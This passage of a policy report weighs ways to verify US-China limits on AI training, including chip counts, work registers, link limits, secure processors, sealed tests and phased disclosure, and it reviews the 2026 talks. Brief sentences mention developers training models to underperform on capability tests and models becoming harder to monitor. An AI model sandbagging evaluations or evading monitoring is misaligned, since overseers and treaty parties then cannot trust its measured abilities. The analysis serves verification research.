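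Inspectors can count chips more exactly than they could measure South Africa's uranium, because chips are separate objects. But the stock is so large that small errors matter. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. An error of one per cent would be 150,000 H100 equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days on the assumptions used earlier.

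A data centre could keep a register of the work its declared chips do. To check it, a verifier would take a saved copy of a model, repeat some of the recorded steps, and see whether the result was the same. Since this exposes the code and the weights, the check would have to take place in a computing centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. The register would also have to account for nearly all of the data centre's computing. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 5% remained unexplained, that would be 3.6 million chip-hours, more than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3.

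Limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips would reveal much less, because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. A group of 128 chips answering users' questions sends out only 4 megabytes a second, even if it writes a million tokens (short pieces of text) a second at four bytes each. Groups training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which for a trillion-parameter model could amount to a terabyte at each step. If the link were limited to 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take 28 hours and 10,000 exchanges would take 32 years. But a developer who found a way to send a hundredth as much data would need only about four months. The limit also wouldn't stop a state from using its chips to write training data for another model.

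A third approach attaches a secure processor to each chip. The processor compares the contents of the chip's memory with the work the chip's owner has declared, and reports only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. They thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

None of these methods finds undeclared sites. Governments can look for those with satellites, spies, and employees willing to talk, as they did in the nuclear field. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start at once and would help check compliance with almost any rule, including one on unreleased models.

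A verifier can test such a model only if its owner admits that it exists. The verifier then has to know that it is testing the right model, that neither side can steal from the other, and that the test measures what matters. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code approved by both sides, may help with the first two. Nvidia's chips already offer a form of this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined state. Hardware can't help ensure that the test measures what matters, and METR has found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

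| Method | What it can show | Readiness, by Scher and Thiergart's estimates | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Number and place of declared chips | Available now | Location and layout of sites |
| Location reports from chips | That chips have not moved | Needs chips that resist tampering | Rough location |
| Limits on data links | That groups of chips can't train together | Small changes to existing equipment | Very little about code |
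| Repeating recorded work | That the register is true | Needs a centre that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, to that centre |
| Secure processors | That work matches the declaration | Under two years of development | A yes or no, if the device is sound |
| Tests in sealed environments | Abilities of a declared model | Simple versions soon, weak against states | Test results |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything, including hidden sites | Available now | Whatever the person knows |

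Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though physical access could often make up for missing technology. So the methods that are ready now tend to reveal more than the least developed ones, which would protect secrets.

### What nuclear inspectors achieved

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more optimistic. It examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system of each type has no known major failure and caught every known serious attempt to cheat. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, including early IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even then, outsiders discovered the programmes, or the countries gave them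 up, before any produced a weapon.

Baker argues that AI verification could become about as hard as nuclear verification, and so manageable, if governments prepare in two ways. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and a modest first system that they could strengthen quickly once there was political will. He considers only rules on training that needs many specialised chips, and even for those, much of the preparation remains to be done three years later. Trusted execution environments are on sale, and outside analysts now track large data centres from space, but the group behind Plan A acknowledged in July 2026 that many of the systems its agreement requires did not exist.

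Detecting violations did not keep states in their nuclear agreements. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after concluding that Russia had developed a banned missile, and inspectors in Iran could report the growth of its uranium stock but could not stop it. A year of warning gave governments time to argue about the evidence, but with AI they might have only weeks.

### Could a state keep declared, inspected latency?

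Japan is open about its ability to make bomb material and lets inspectors check it, but nobody can inspect its future intentions. This suggests that verification conflicts with hiding what a state possesses, but not with leaving its intentions ambiguous. If so, a state could declare its chips, admit inspectors, and promise not to train AI models beyond some limit, while keeping the ability to exceed it.

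The idea holds up best for chips. A state with 100,000 declared H100s and continuous inspection could still break out, but it would have to expel the inspectors first, which would alert its rivals. If the chips achieved 40% of their rated speed, it would then need about 15 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The NPT similarly requires a state to give three months' notice before it leaves. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openly abandoning a deal is also less dangerous to the other side than secret cheating, because the response can begin immediately.

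The nuclear comparison holds up less well for speed. Japan's rivals can estimate how long its plants would take to supply plutonium for a bomb because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. The 15-day breakout time for AI would shrink to about two and a half days after a year of better algorithms at the published rate, and inspectors who count chips would not see a private improvement that cut it to one day. An AI state can therefore hide its breakout time without breaking any rule about chips. Rivals who can't judge how long they have will either demand access to its research or assume the worst.

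Secretly keeping a model is a problem only if the agreement forbids possessing it. No inspector could prove that a state has no copy of a model it trained before signing, because a copy could be on a drive in a safe, so a ban on the model would be impossible to verify. An agreement could instead limit the chips available to run it. The state might keep its secret, but its rivals would still know roughly how many copies it could run. A chip limit wouldn't help against a model that is dangerous on a few hundred chips, such as one that designs weapons.

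A state that declares its latent capability also gives up the deterrence that comes from its enemies' uncertainty, which Japan could do without and Iran could not. In AI, a state with a powerful ally or secure nuclear weapons could therefore accept inspection of its latent capability. A state with neither might prefer to leave its enemies guessing, and an agreement that depends on inspection would not suit it.

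### Ways to show less

Governments could reduce the conflict between inspection and security by disclosing their chips in stages. Each state could list all its sites and chips on a given day, encrypt the list, and hand over the encrypted file with a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered an entry. The other side would then choose a few entries at a time for the state to decrypt. If a list of 100 sites included five false entries, opening ten at random would give a 42% chance of finding at least one, and opening thirty would give an 84% chance. Most locations would stay secret in the early stages. The method doesn't reveal sites missing from the list, but if a satellite later finds one, the state can't claim to have declared it.

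Phased disclosure fits how verification has developed. Baker notes that every strong nuclear verification system followed a weaker one, and that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The order of the stages matters because each must offer some security in return for what it exposes. A state that reveals its data centres in the first stage has given its rival a target list, and may get no assurance about unreleased models until the last stage.

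The sensor in the INF Treaty is the precedent for checks that confirm compliance and reveal nothing more. Secure processors and sealed tests would do the same for AI, but both states have to trust the device. The inspected state fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspecting state fears that its rival has tampered with it. If the two build it together, each learns how the other protects its computers. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party, which would keep what it learns and report only on compliance. Both sides would have to believe that it is impartial and that no spy has joined its staff. It is difficult to promise that there are no spies after some worked among the UN inspectors in Iraq.

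METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what a trusted outsider can do for one company. Readers of its redacted assessment had to trust METR's judgement, and a rival government would have far less reason to do so.

What an agreement limits also determines how much inspectors have to see. Compute is easier to count than capability, and Scher and Thiergart use a threshold for training compute as a stand-in for risk, since nobody yet knows how to specify which models are safe. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 16,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training an equally capable model would take about 2,700 H100s after one year and 450 after two. Inspectors who at first visited only a few giant sites would eventually have to visit ordinary server rooms. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring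 even quite small data centres, because several sites of about 5,000 chips might train a model together.

A limit on measured capability would not need constant adjustment, but it would require developers to submit their best models and testers to measure those models' capabilities accurately. It would also reward developers for training models to underperform. It seems more practical to count chips to identify where frontier training could take place, and to run sealed tests on models from those sites. This approach would miss a small project with unusually good methods.

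A cruder option is to restrict the civilian technology as well. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and checked compliance without inspectors, if they had been willing to live without cars. A cap on chips or a ban on new data centres would make cheating more visible in the same way. It would also mean giving up services that more than a billion people now use.

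### Objections to the trade-off

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that spies can already reach most AI companies, inspection would reveal little that rivals don't already have. It would also be less necessary, since each state could check the other by espionage, as the naval powers did. But stolen evidence is hard to use. A government may lose its source if it shows how it knows about a secret training run, and may not be believed if it doesn't.

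Other scholars blame domestic politics, or belief in the value of superiority, for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority would still prefer to have it at lower cost, and that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because the other side won't permit enough inspection. This is plausible for missiles, but some American officials and companies expect a lead in AI to bring wealth as well as security, so they would lose something from a verified limit even if it exposed no secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can lead rivals to seek agreements. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception risk a deal with intensive verification. On that account, a change of government in Washington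 or Beijing might make inspections possible where better hardware alone would not.

AI might eventually ease this trade-off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a rival's models and report only its verdict, or that developers could train models to refuse work that violates an agreement. Both ideas depend on knowing that a model will behave as intended even when a government tries to subvert it. Recent models have become harder to monitor, so an agreement can't yet rely on either idea.

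### States outside an agreement

A deal between the United States and China would leave other latent states free to continue. Baker notes that those states would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred, or blocked by other means. Most are far behind in compute, and Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. The controls also push China to make its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further curbs to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South.

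During a pause, outsiders would close the gap with the leaders because only outsiders could keep working. They could also rent their data centres to a party that wanted to cheat. Such rentals are already an issue for export controls, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened rules on Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

The European reserve that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose would be a difficult case. Its chips, held ready for a crisis, could train a capable model within weeks, and Washington and Beijing might each suspect the other of using them. But Europe would gain little from ambiguity, so it could declare the chips and accept inspections while giving up less than the United States or China would. A state that wants a hidden model to deter a stronger neighbour has no such reason to join an agreement, and two rivals that verify each other's limits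 might find that they had exposed themselves to that state. An agreement that relied on an international inspectorate like the IAEA could include such states, but only if their neighbours also joined.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI under President Biden. Fudan University traces the dialogue to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, and a first round followed in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that both leaders wanted government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

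The main result came with Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both sides' published statements. Both sides agreed to a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be by November 2026, and the Chinese government said in November. Neither statement on AI mentions inspections, declarations or any other way to check what the other side is doing.

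One incident shows why a channel might be useful. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were already on their way to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's finding. The commentary links the incident to the September talks only by their dates. It says the channel is still a concept and the two sides disagree over who decides what counts as a serious threat.

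On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and that each side would be able to warn the other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

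Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. He did not say how this would be verified. It would be one of the hardest promises to check, because inspectors would need to see how command systems work, which is among the secrets armed forces guard most closely. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were.

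It is unclear whether the separate November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December, the public record contains no agreement between them to verify anything about AI.

The incident channel may nevertheless reduce ambiguity a little. A state that warns its rival about an unreleased model has to admit that the model exists, which gives it a reason to stay silent in the cases that would worry the rival most. Exchanging test methods is easier, because a state can explain how it tests models without sharing the results. Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common duties would be fairly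 easy to check, since releases are public, but they would not apply to models that are never released.
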